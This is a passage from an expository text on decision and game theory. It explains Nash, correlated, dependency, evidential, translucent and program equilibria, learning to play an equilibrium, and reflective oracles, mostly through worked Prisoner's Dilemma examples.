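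Schwarz agrees that it can be useful to be someone who resists blackmail and cooperates with a twin, but he thinks the way to achieve this is to change what the agent wants. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, an agent who cares about her twin as much as herself counts their combined payoff. Cooperating gives a total of 4 rather than 3 if the twin cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the twin defects, so CDT now recommends cooperating. Likewise, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in won't pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble Schwarz, because he thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

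## What does Nash equilibrium assume about a change of choice?

In most of the examples so far, only one agent was choosing, and the predictor, seller or twin was part of her problem. In a game, every player is choosing. A solution concept is a rule for deciding which combinations of their choices count as stable or rational. Nash's solution concept includes the counterfactual assumption that when one player considers a change, the others' strategies stay the same.

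Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the column player will cooperate with probability a if she cooperates and with probability b if she defects. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, her expected payoff is 2a from cooperating and 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b from defecting. Cooperating is better if a − b is above 1/2. Nash equilibrium assumes that a and b are equal, so she defects.

This makes sense for two strangers who reason independently. Her beliefs are then decoupled, meaning that her choice tells her nothing about what others choose at the same time. An EDT player with decoupled beliefs also sets a equal to b, so she concludes that she should defect, as a CDT player does. A CDT player sets them equal even against a twin. Nash's rule therefore suits anyone with decoupled beliefs and anyone who follows CDT, but not an EDT player who thinks the other player reasons as she does.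 For her, a may be close to 1 and b close to 0, and under the rule she would compare outcomes that two copies would almost never produce.

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match, and the second wins a dollar from the first if they don't. If the second player can foresee the first player's choice, then her choosing heads is a sign that he will show tails, so she would rather have chosen tails. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) cites an analysis by Joyce and Gibbard in which neither heads nor tails passes the ratification test, but tossing a fair coin does. She also tosses a fair coin in the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the players can instead read each other's programs before they act, rewriting one program can cause the other player to act differently. Game theorists then treat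 the programs as the strategies, which leads to program equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium holds the other player's strategy fixed, but his acts can still change in response to hers. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. The column player uses a grim trigger, so he cooperates until she defects and then defects forever. If she always cooperates, she gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If she always defects, she gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 3 + 9 = 12. Her defection changes his later acts because his strategy responds to what he sees, but the strategy is the same in both calculations. Two grim triggers are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and players who use Nash's rule can cooperate. The rule only excludes the possibility that changing her strategy would change his, or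 that changing her act would change his act in the same round.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomise do so independently. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let players base their actions on outside events, as drivers do with a traffic light. The result, correlated equilibrium, might seem to cover players whose choices vary together.

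Consider two drivers who meet at a junction, with these payoffs:

| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A device picks one of the three cells in which somebody yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go knows that the other was told to yield, so going is worth 7 and yielding 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers do best by obeying, and each gets 5 on average. If they randomised independently in a Nash equilibrium, each would yield with probability 2/3 and get about 4.67.

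The general condition is that, for every player i, every signal sᵢ telling that player what to do, and every alternative act rᵢ,

Σ P(a₋ᵢ | sᵢ) · u(sᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ P(a₋ᵢ | sᵢ) · u(rᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over all a₋ᵢ

where a₋ᵢ stands for what the other players do. The same probabilities appear on both sides. They depend on the signal a player receives, but not on whether she obeys it. The device makes the acts correlate, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes that everyone else will act as before.

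No signaling device can make cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma a correlated equilibrium. If a light is the signal for both players to cooperate, and the row player is sure the column player will obey it, she gets 2 by obeying and 3 by defecting.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, assigned probabilities to everything, including a player's own choice. If players share a prior of this kind and each maximises expected utility given what she knows, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's players have beliefs about themselves, as an embedded agent would, but they don't use their own hypothetical choices as evidence about the other players.

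### Learning to play an equilibrium

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others and those beliefs are correct. The strongest argument for expecting Nash equilibria is that players who interact for long enough will learn to have correct beliefs.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that players can learn to play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Several players repeat a game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees what everyone does and begins with a prior over the strategies the others might be using. She chooses a strategy that maximises her expected discounted payoff and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose every prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive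 probability to the strategies the others are using. Then, for any ε above zero, play eventually becomes close, with probability 1, to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The argument has two main steps. First, if a player gives the truth a prior probability w, however small, her total excess prediction error over the infinite game is at most proportional to log(1/w). When w is one in a thousand, this bound is about 10 bits, the error from treating ten certain events as tosses of a fair coin. Because the total is finite, her forecasts must eventually become accurate. Second, a best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to what the others will actually do.

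The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma provides a small example. Suppose each player thinks the other uses a grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Using a grim trigger herself is worth

20q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 11q

and always defecting is worth

12q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 2q

so she uses the trigger if q is above 1/9. Both possible best responses are strategies that the other player considers possible, so each prior has a grain of truth. If both players start with q above 1/9, they cooperate forever, and if both start below it, they defect forever. If one starts above and the other below, they are both defecting by the second round. They always end up in a Nash equilibrium, but their priors determine which one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe Kalai and Lehrer's richer version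 of this example, in which a player may also plan to cooperate until some particular round and then defect.

### What experience never tests

Players learn only from what happens, so they can be right about the course of play and still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose both players always cooperate, whatever the other does, but each is certain that the other uses a grim trigger. Each is playing a best response to her beliefs, because she thinks a single defection would reduce her total from 20 to 12. Her forecasts of actual play all come true. But if she always defected, she would get 3 in every round, or 30 in total. She doesn't find this out because, given her belief, she never defects.

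These players are in a subjective Nash equilibrium. Each plays a best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens. Their strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium, since either could gain by defecting, but their behavior is the same as in one. Replacing each player's response to a deviation with the response the other player expected turns both strategies into grim triggers, which do form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody deviates, so the replacement doesn't change what happens. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore concerns how the players behave, and the threats that make the corresponding equilibrium stable may exist only in their beliefs.

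#### Where decoupled beliefs enter

The theorem assumes decoupled beliefs at the step where a player chooses her best response. She evaluates each of her own strategies against the same set of probabilities for the others' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues explicitly assume that each player treats the others' strategies as independent draws from a class. The prediction step doesn't depend on decoupled beliefs, because a player can learn to forecast a sequence of events whether or not she treats her own acts as evidence.

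Suppose two copies of a deterministic agent play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each starts with a probability of q = 0.05 that the other plays grim trigger. Each expects 9.55 from grim trigger and 10.1 from always defecting, so both always defect and get 10. If each had assumed that its copy would choose the same strategy, it would have expected 20 from grim trigger and 10 from always defecting, and both would have cooperated.

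Experience won't correct them, because after a thousand rounds of mutual defection, "the other player always defects" and "the other player does whatever I do" fit the record equally well. These hypotheses differ only about what would happen if she cooperated, and she never does. Copies that began with a higher q would cooperate, but only because each believed the other was using a grim trigger.

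Like the exploring agent's theft, a random act of cooperation doesn't show what would have happened if the copies' shared reasoning had favoured cooperation. If the copies experimented, each using a private coin, a copy whose coin made her cooperate would usually see the other defect. A defender of Nash's rule could take this as evidence that their acts are independent, but she would have cooperated because of her coin, not because of the reasoning the copies share.

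The learning argument is therefore strong for players who already evaluate a deviation by holding the other players' strategies fixed, but it gives other players little reason to start doing so.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

Even for players with decoupled beliefs, the theorem applies only if each player's prior includes the strategy the other player will actually use. That strategy is a best response to the other player's own prior, so whether one prior meets this condition depends on the other.

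In repeated Matching Pennies, suppose each player thinks the other tosses a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. The first player's best response is to count how often the second has shown each side and show the more common one. The second player also counts, but shows the opposite of the first player's more common side. Neither is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so each uses a strategy the other thought impossible. Adding these counting rules to the priors would not fix this, because the best response to someone who counts is to keep the same count, work out what they will show next and choose accordingly, which is another new strategy.

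As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the difficulty is general. If player 1's best response isn't among player 2's hypotheses, we can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs, and her new best response may not be among player 1's hypotheses. If we add that too, player 1's best response may change again. To stop this, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

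One trivial solution is for each player to be certain from the start that the other will play their part in a particular Nash equilibrium. Both are then right, but this assumes what learning was supposed to explain. No prior, however broad, allows a player to learn every possible strategy. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will play left or right, there is a strategy that plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of 1/2 or less, and right otherwise, so every forecast about this opponent is wrong by at least 1/2.

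Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that many sets between these extremes fail too. He considers neutral sets of strategies, which roughly means sets that don't depend on the payoffs, treat players and actions alike, and include trivial variants of any strategy they contain. For every strategy that randomises, a neutral set must also include a deterministic one that chooses only actions the randomising strategy might have chosen. Examples include the set of all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds and the set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out.

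Take a neutral set for repeated Matching Pennies and suppose that each player can learn to predict any strategy in it.

1. For any deterministic strategy s that the first player might use, the second player has a strategy s′ that beats it in every round. Against s′, the first player loses a dollar each time, though she could have broken even on average by tossing a fair coin.
2. If s is nevertheless a best response to her beliefs, she must be so sure that he won't use s′ that she could never learn to predict it.
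3. But if s is in her set, neutrality puts some such s′ in his, and she was supposed to be able to learn every strategy in his set.
4. So no deterministic strategy in her set is a best response. A randomising strategy can be a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are too, and at least one of those is in the set. Her best response must therefore lie outside the set altogether.

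The result holds for Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and a common coordination game no matter how patient the players are, and for many other games if the players are impatient enough. It doesn't apply to the grim-trigger example because the set of strategies there isn't neutral, since it leaves out those you get by swapping cooperation and defection.

Nachbar concludes only that caution and optimisation don't guarantee successful learning, not that failure is likely. He extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), Norman replies that for convergence, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in a set. Under this weaker requirement, players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

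### Reflective oracles

A different response is to construct a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. This is difficult because players who try to predict one another may be unable to do so. If two programs play Matching Pennies and each decides by running the other, neither ever finishes. Nor can two deterministic programs both predict each other correctly, because one of them must lose, and that one would have used its prediction to make the opposite choice.

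Fallenstein and colleagues give the programs access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves problems no ordinary program can. A program can query it on whether machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where M may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

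This randomness prevents paradoxes. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 half the time, and either answer is acceptable. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently at once. Their proof uses a generalised form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, whose original form Nash used in 1950 to prove that his equilibria exist.

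An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. It describes a machine E that works out the utility of each act on a scale from 0 to 1 and returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the act the answer indicates. E finds the utility of an act by running the whole world with the agent's output replaced by that act and every other program left unchanged. The agent therefore follows causal decision theory (CDT). Other players need no special treatment because they are also programs in the world.

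When several of these agents meet in a game, they play a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, there is also a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to answer at random, so each agent shows heads half the time. The agents all consult the same oracle, and if a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one they play.

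#### From single games to learning

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to construct a large class of environments, including ones that contain other Bayesian agents. A program with access to the oracle can compute the best response to a prior over this class, so the best response already belongs to the class.

A Bayesian agent that doesn't know what game it is playing may never try an act that looks bad under its prior, and so may keep playing badly. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this converge to ε-Nash equilibria even in unknown games.

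According to Wyeth and colleagues, this work did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. Their own class of strategies contains every computable strategy, along with best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players whose beliefs range over this class converge to ε-Nash equilibria in known repeated games. These equilibria sometimes require randomising, though a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise. No program can compute the strategies exactly, but they are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine how close they are.

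The convergence results don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a longer treatment of these results, points out that two Thompson samplers needn't learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium.

#### Modelling a copy and defecting against it

Agents with a reflective oracle can model each other without infinite regress, and may even know that they run identical programs, but they still defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Let act 0 be cooperating and act 1 defecting, and divide the payoffs by 3 so they lie between 0 and 1. Defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the copy does, so E returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle therefore answers yes, and both agents defect.

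Suppose E instead replaced the output of both copies, as FDT recommends. Mutual defection would then have a utility of 1/3 and mutual cooperation 2/3, so E would return 1 with probability (1/3 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle would answer no, and both agents would cooperate. The oracle gives accurate answers in both cases. The agents reach a Nash equilibrium in the first case because E changes one agent's output without changing its copy's program.

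## Which solution concepts allow for linked choices?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to the row player whatever she does, and cooperating costs her 1. Her expected payoff is therefore

1 + 2 × (chance that the other player cooperates) − (chance that she cooperates)

so, as before, cooperating pays if it goes with a rise of more than 1/2 in the chance that the other player cooperates. Unlike Nash equilibrium, some solution concepts allow such a rise, either because her choice is evidence about the other player's choice or because the other player can find out about it and respond.

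### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed the simplest of these concepts in 1983. He called players superrational if they assume that good reasoning leads everyone in the same position to the same answer. In a symmetric game, a superrational player uses the strategy that would be best if everyone used it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so she cooperates. She doesn't consider defecting alone, because any reason she had to defect would be a reason for the other player too.

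Superrational players can share a strategy and still act differently. Suppose two people can each claim a $100 prize, but neither gets it if both claim it. If each claims it with probability p, each expects 100p(1 − p) dollars. This is highest at p = 1/2, so each tosses a coin, and half the time one of them wins the prize.

Some philosophers had already argued for cooperation from a "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) accepts their conclusion but finds the argument insufficient. Two orthodox players who both defect also act in the same way, so the principle doesn't explain why cooperating is the rational choice. The principle is also hard to apply to asymmetric games. If one player would get 3.5 instead of 3 for defecting alone, the two are no longer in the same situation, though they may still reason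 in much the same way.

### Dependency equilibrium

Wolfgang Spohn designed dependency equilibria to avoid both problems. He had the idea about two decades before he published it, but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense. It first appeared in Spohn (2003), *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*.

In a dependency equilibrium, each player chooses an act, and a single probability distribution P covers all combinations of acts. P may contain any correlation between the players. The condition is that every act a with positive probability satisfies

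Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · u(a′, b), summed over the other player's acts b

for every alternative act a′, and that the same holds for the other player. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying her signal uses the same probabilities as before. Here she uses the probabilities that go with the act she is considering, as EDT recommends.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a whole family of dependency equilibria, in which each player cooperates with probability x:

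| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Row defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

The column player cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the row player cooperates and x/2 if she defects. The difference is 1/2 for every x, so both acts give her an expected payoff of 1 + x and she is indifferent between them. When x is 1/2, the players' acts match with probability 3/4, the same probability at which an EDT player with an imperfect copy was indifferent.

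A second family is asymmetric. At one end, three outcomes are equally likely: both players cooperate, both defect, or only the column player cooperates. The row player then gets 2 on average and the column player gets 1. By his own estimate, the column player can't do better. He expects 1 if he cooperates, because she then cooperates half the time, and 1 if he defects, because she then certainly defects.

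#### The limit definition

When x is 0 or 1, one of the acts has probability zero, and the condition again runs into 0/0. Spohn therefore defines dependency equilibria through a limit. P is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that approaches P, gives every combination of acts positive probability, and satisfies

lim Σ Pᵣ(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ Pᵣ(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

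for every act a that has positive probability under P and every alternative a′, with the same condition for the other player.

Mutual cooperation meets this definition. Let both players defect together with a small probability e, let each player defect alone with probability e², and let both cooperate otherwise. If the row player defects, the column player also defects with probability e/(e + e²) = 1/(1 + e). As e approaches 0, this probability approaches 1, so the value of defecting approaches 1 while the value of cooperating approaches 2.

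Mutual defection also meets it. If each player independently cooperates with probability e, cooperating is worth 2e and defecting is worth 1 + 2e. As e approaches 0, these values approach 0 and 1.

The two sequences represent different beliefs about unplayed acts. Players depart from the equilibrium together in the first and separately in the second. If they departed from mutual defection together, the value of cooperating would approach 2 and defecting would no longer be best. But the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so both outcomes qualify.

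#### Which outcomes qualify

One player cooperating while the other defects is not a dependency equilibrium. The cooperator gets 0, but defecting would guarantee her at least 1. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus develop the theory in a later paper, *Dependency Equilibria*. They prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium expects less than the best payoff she can guarantee with a single act. They also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

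Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. In the game of the two drivers at a junction, one such outcome is that both yield and get 6 each. Among outcomes that treat the drivers equally, the best correlated equilibrium gives each driver 5.25 and the best Nash equilibrium gives each about 4.67.

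The definition doesn't require symmetry, so it also applies to games such as a small ultimatum game. One player proposes to split $4 either 3 to 1 in her own favour or 2 to 2, and the other accepts or rejects without seeing the proposal. If he rejects, both get nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, she proposes the unequal split and he accepts. The equal split is a dependency equilibrium if she thinks he would reject an unequal proposal with a probability of at least 1/3, since she could then expect at most 2/3 × $3 = $2 from it, no more than she gets from the equal split.

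Other dependency equilibria are much less attractive. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. If each player is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects nothing from either option, so always failing to coordinate is a dependency equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, an arrangement in which the coins always match is also a dependency equilibrium, even though the second player loses every time, because he expects to lose whichever side he shows.

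#### The charge of magical thinking

The players in these games choose separately, so neither choice can influence the other. Spohn admits that dependency equilibria therefore look like causal nonsense. Even if Bob saw what Ann had done before he chose, only his act could depend on hers.

He answers that two events can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common cause. People's beliefs and desires cause their choices, and people affect one another's beliefs and desires long before they play. In an example from Spohn and his colleagues, the two prisoners in the original story have committed crimes together for years and have had plenty of time to form connected expectations. They needn't give up those expectations when the police put them in separate cells.

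A common cause explains how players can expect their acts to match without believing that either act affects the other, but it won't persuade a causal theorist to cooperate. The smoking lesion was also a common cause, and a CDT agent who knew about it still smoked. An FDT agent's choice would depend on whether the prisoners' shared history gave them the same way of deciding or only similar tastes. Spohn's fuller reply is that a model of a decision should include the agent's own deliberation among the causes. Players can then keep the connection between them, which makes cooperation rational, or break it and defect. He only sketches this reply in the 2007 paper, and it isn't obvious how a prisoner could keep or break a connection with someone she can't affect.

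### Evidential equilibrium

*Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) starts from experimental evidence. In many one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half or more of the subjects cooperate, and those who cooperate expect most others to do the same.

In their model, each player has a social projection function, which takes a strategy she might use and returns the strategies she would then expect from the others. For a player who regards the others as just like herself, this is the identity function, so if she considers cooperating with probability p, she expects them to cooperate with probability p. In the report's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, her expected payoff is 1 + 2p − p = 1 + p. This is highest when p is 1, so she cooperates.

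An evidential equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player does as well as possible according to her own projection function, which need not be accurate. Suppose the row player has an identity function, so she expects the column player to choose whatever she chooses, while he is certain that she will cooperate whatever he does. She cooperates and he defects. Her expectation is false and she gets 0, but this is still an evidential equilibrium. It can't be a dependency equilibrium, in which both players' expectations come from one distribution that also describes how they act.

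Al-Nowaihi and Dhami call an evidential equilibrium consistent if everyone's expectations about what actually happens are correct. Mutual cooperation between two players with identity functions is consistent. If every player's function is constant, so that she infers nothing about the others from her own strategy, the consistent evidential equilibria are the Nash equilibria.

These players don't need to know anything about one another's projection functions, and they don't try to exploit them. Each maximises a function of her own strategy. This fits some of the evidence well. In surveys before the 1980 American presidential election, 87% of Democratic voters expected Carter to win and 80% of Republican voters expected Reagan to win, though both groups could read the same polls. But wishful thinking might produce similar figures.

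#### A mistake or a rule of reason?

Spohn presents his players as rational, but al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard evidential reasoning as a useful but invalid rule of thumb. They illustrate this with Calvinists who believe that God decided at the beginning of time whom to save.

| | Good works | No good works |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 2 | 3 |
| Not saved | 0 | 1 |

A believer who does good works with probability q, and who takes this as a sign that he is saved with probability q, expects a payoff of 1 + 2q − q = 1 + q. This increases with q, so he devotes himself to good works. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami object that good works are not worth the effort whether or not he is saved, so by ordinary logic he should not do them.

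The student who decided not to study for his exam reasoned the same way, and CDT and EDT disagree about when such reasoning is sound. So the Calvinist example shows that a causal theorist should call evidential reasoning a mistake, but gives an evidential theorist no new reason to agree.

### Translucent players

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass relax a different assumption, that nobody can detect a change of strategy. In ordinary life, people reveal a change of plan by blushing or hesitating. A translucent player thinks that if she switches from the strategy she intended to use, the others may notice and change theirs.

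*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) builds linked choices into the definition of a best response. A player's beliefs about the others depend on both the strategy she intends and the strategy she would switch to. Her intended strategy is a best response if its expected payoff is at least as high as that of any switch, given her beliefs about what the others would do in each case. Nash's rule is the special case in which those beliefs are the same whether or not she switches.

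Suppose the row player intends to cooperate. She thinks that the column player will cooperate with probability q, that he would notice a switch with probability t, and that he would defect if he noticed. Keeping to her plan is worth 2q. Switching to defection lowers his chance of cooperating to (1 − t)q and is worth 1 + 2(1 − t)q. She keeps to her plan if

tq ≥ 1/2

If she is sure that he means to cooperate, so that q is 1, she cooperates whenever t exceeds 1/2. If she is 80% sure, t must be at least 0.625. In general, when cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, the condition is tqb ≥ c. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller.

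The theory also predicts how group size affects cooperation. Suppose each of N people has a dollar, and each dollar put into a common pool pays 40 cents to every member. Someone who contributes her dollar loses 60 cents on it. If t and q are both 1/2, her backing out lowers each other member's probability of contributing by 1/4, which costs her an expected 10 cents per member. She therefore contributes if there are at least six others. As the theory predicts, experiments find more cooperation in larger groups in games of this type, and less in price competition between larger numbers of firms.

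Capraro and Halpern point to an experiment by Shafir and Tversky as further support. About 90% of subjects defected when they knew what the other player had done, but only 63% did when they didn't know. This fits because someone whose opponent has already moved has no reason to fear detection. But evidential players would show the same pattern, because once they know the other player's choice, their own is no longer evidence about it. A theory by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about others' payoffs, also predicts the regularities that Capraro and Halpern list for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

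The subjects in such experiments usually play strangers through computers, so the other players can't see their faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs into the laboratory that suit everyday life but arguably don't apply in the experiment. These beliefs may explain why people cooperate, but they don't make cooperating a good way to earn money in the experiment.

If all players are translucent and their beliefs about one another are correct, they are in a translucent equilibrium. According to the 2016 version of *Translucent Players*, every Nash equilibrium is also a translucent equilibrium, so mutual defection remains possible. A translucent equilibrium cannot have one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator could only gain by defecting.

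### Program equilibrium

In a setting that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the others' source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player could gain by changing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperating if they match and defecting otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

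This equilibrium is fragile. If one player adds a blank line to her program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two people who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different texts and get 1 each.

#### Looking for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a more tolerant program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The wording of the opponent's program doesn't matter as long as FairBot can prove what it does.

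When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate, given enough time to search, because of Löb's theorem:

1. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that S is provable.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if S is provable, S is true.
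4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Here Löb's theorem gets both players the better outcome, although it led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller bill. No other program can do better against FairBot. If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets at most 2.

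#### Running the opponent

Searching for proofs is slow. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a simple fix, the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so both of the original players cooperate.

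A program that always defects meets cooperation only when the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright, so it earns

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is less than 2 if ε is below 1/2. More generally, a program that cooperates with probability p meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Its expected payoff is

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When ε is below 1/2, this rises with p, so no program that finishes running can earn more than 2.

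Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two kinds of FairBot also cooperate with each other. If it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates, the proof-based program finds the proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, whether it does so outright or by copying. This shows that if the ε-grounded program's cooperation is provable, it happens, and Löb's theorem again implies that it is provable. Two designers can therefore reach cooperation without agreeing on a method, which was impossible with the text-comparing program.

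Oesterheld's method extends to other two-player games, where it works much like a repeated game in which each simulation is an earlier round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why the simulations may never end when there are more players. With three players, a program that doesn't stop runs both of its opponents. If the chance of stopping, ε, is 0.1, each run starts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 further runs on average, so the simulations can multiply forever. If all the programs could read the same stream of random numbers, every branch could stop at the same depth.

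### Similarity scores

Few agents can read each other's code in full, but many know roughly how alike they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and co-authors, studies players who see only a number measuring how different they are. Each player submits a policy that assigns an action to each possible value of that number.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a score is always "alike" when the two players' policies are the same, and is also "alike" in a fraction h of cases when they differ. If both players submit the policy "cooperate if the score is 'alike', and otherwise defect", both get 2. If one player switches to always defecting, the policies differ, so the other player cooperates only with probability h. The defector then gets 1 + 2h on average, which is less than 2 if h is below 1/2. The score can therefore support cooperation even if it is wrong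 in nearly half of the cases when the policies differ.

Players can also ignore the score. The paper proves that every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when they do, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the score gives no information, every equilibrium leads to play that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

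In the paper's experiments, simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate on the basis of such a similarity score. Starting conditions matter because two networks with random settings differ a great deal, and neither gains by cooperating with an opponent that treats it as different. The experiments therefore began by training networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. The results show that learners can maintain cooperation based on similarity, but they give less evidence about whether learners would discover it without this initial training.

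### Do these concepts allow too much?

Linked choices can support cooperation, but they can also support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, named after an older result about repeated games. The payoffs that players can get in program equilibria are exactly those that some combination of strategies can produce and that give each player at least as much as she could get if the others tried to minimize her payoff.

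In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, and an opponent who defects can keep her from getting more. So any possible pair of payoffs qualifies if both players get at least 1. For example, suppose the row player's program always cooperates and the column player's program cooperates 60% of the time, with each switching to defection if the other's text differs from the specified one. The row player gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the column player gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Any other program would get the row player at most 1.

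Many outcomes are also dependency equilibria. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents who treat their own cooperation as evidence about distant agents they can't affect. It proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if there is some fallback combination of strategies for which no player could do better than in that outcome when everyone else plays the fallback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as the fallback, every outcome that gives both players at least 1 again qualifies.

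A typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria form a continuous space whose dimension grows quickly with the number of acts. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) gives a formula for the dimension of the algebraic surface that contains them. With two players, the surface is a curve if each has two acts and has 81 dimensions if each has ten.

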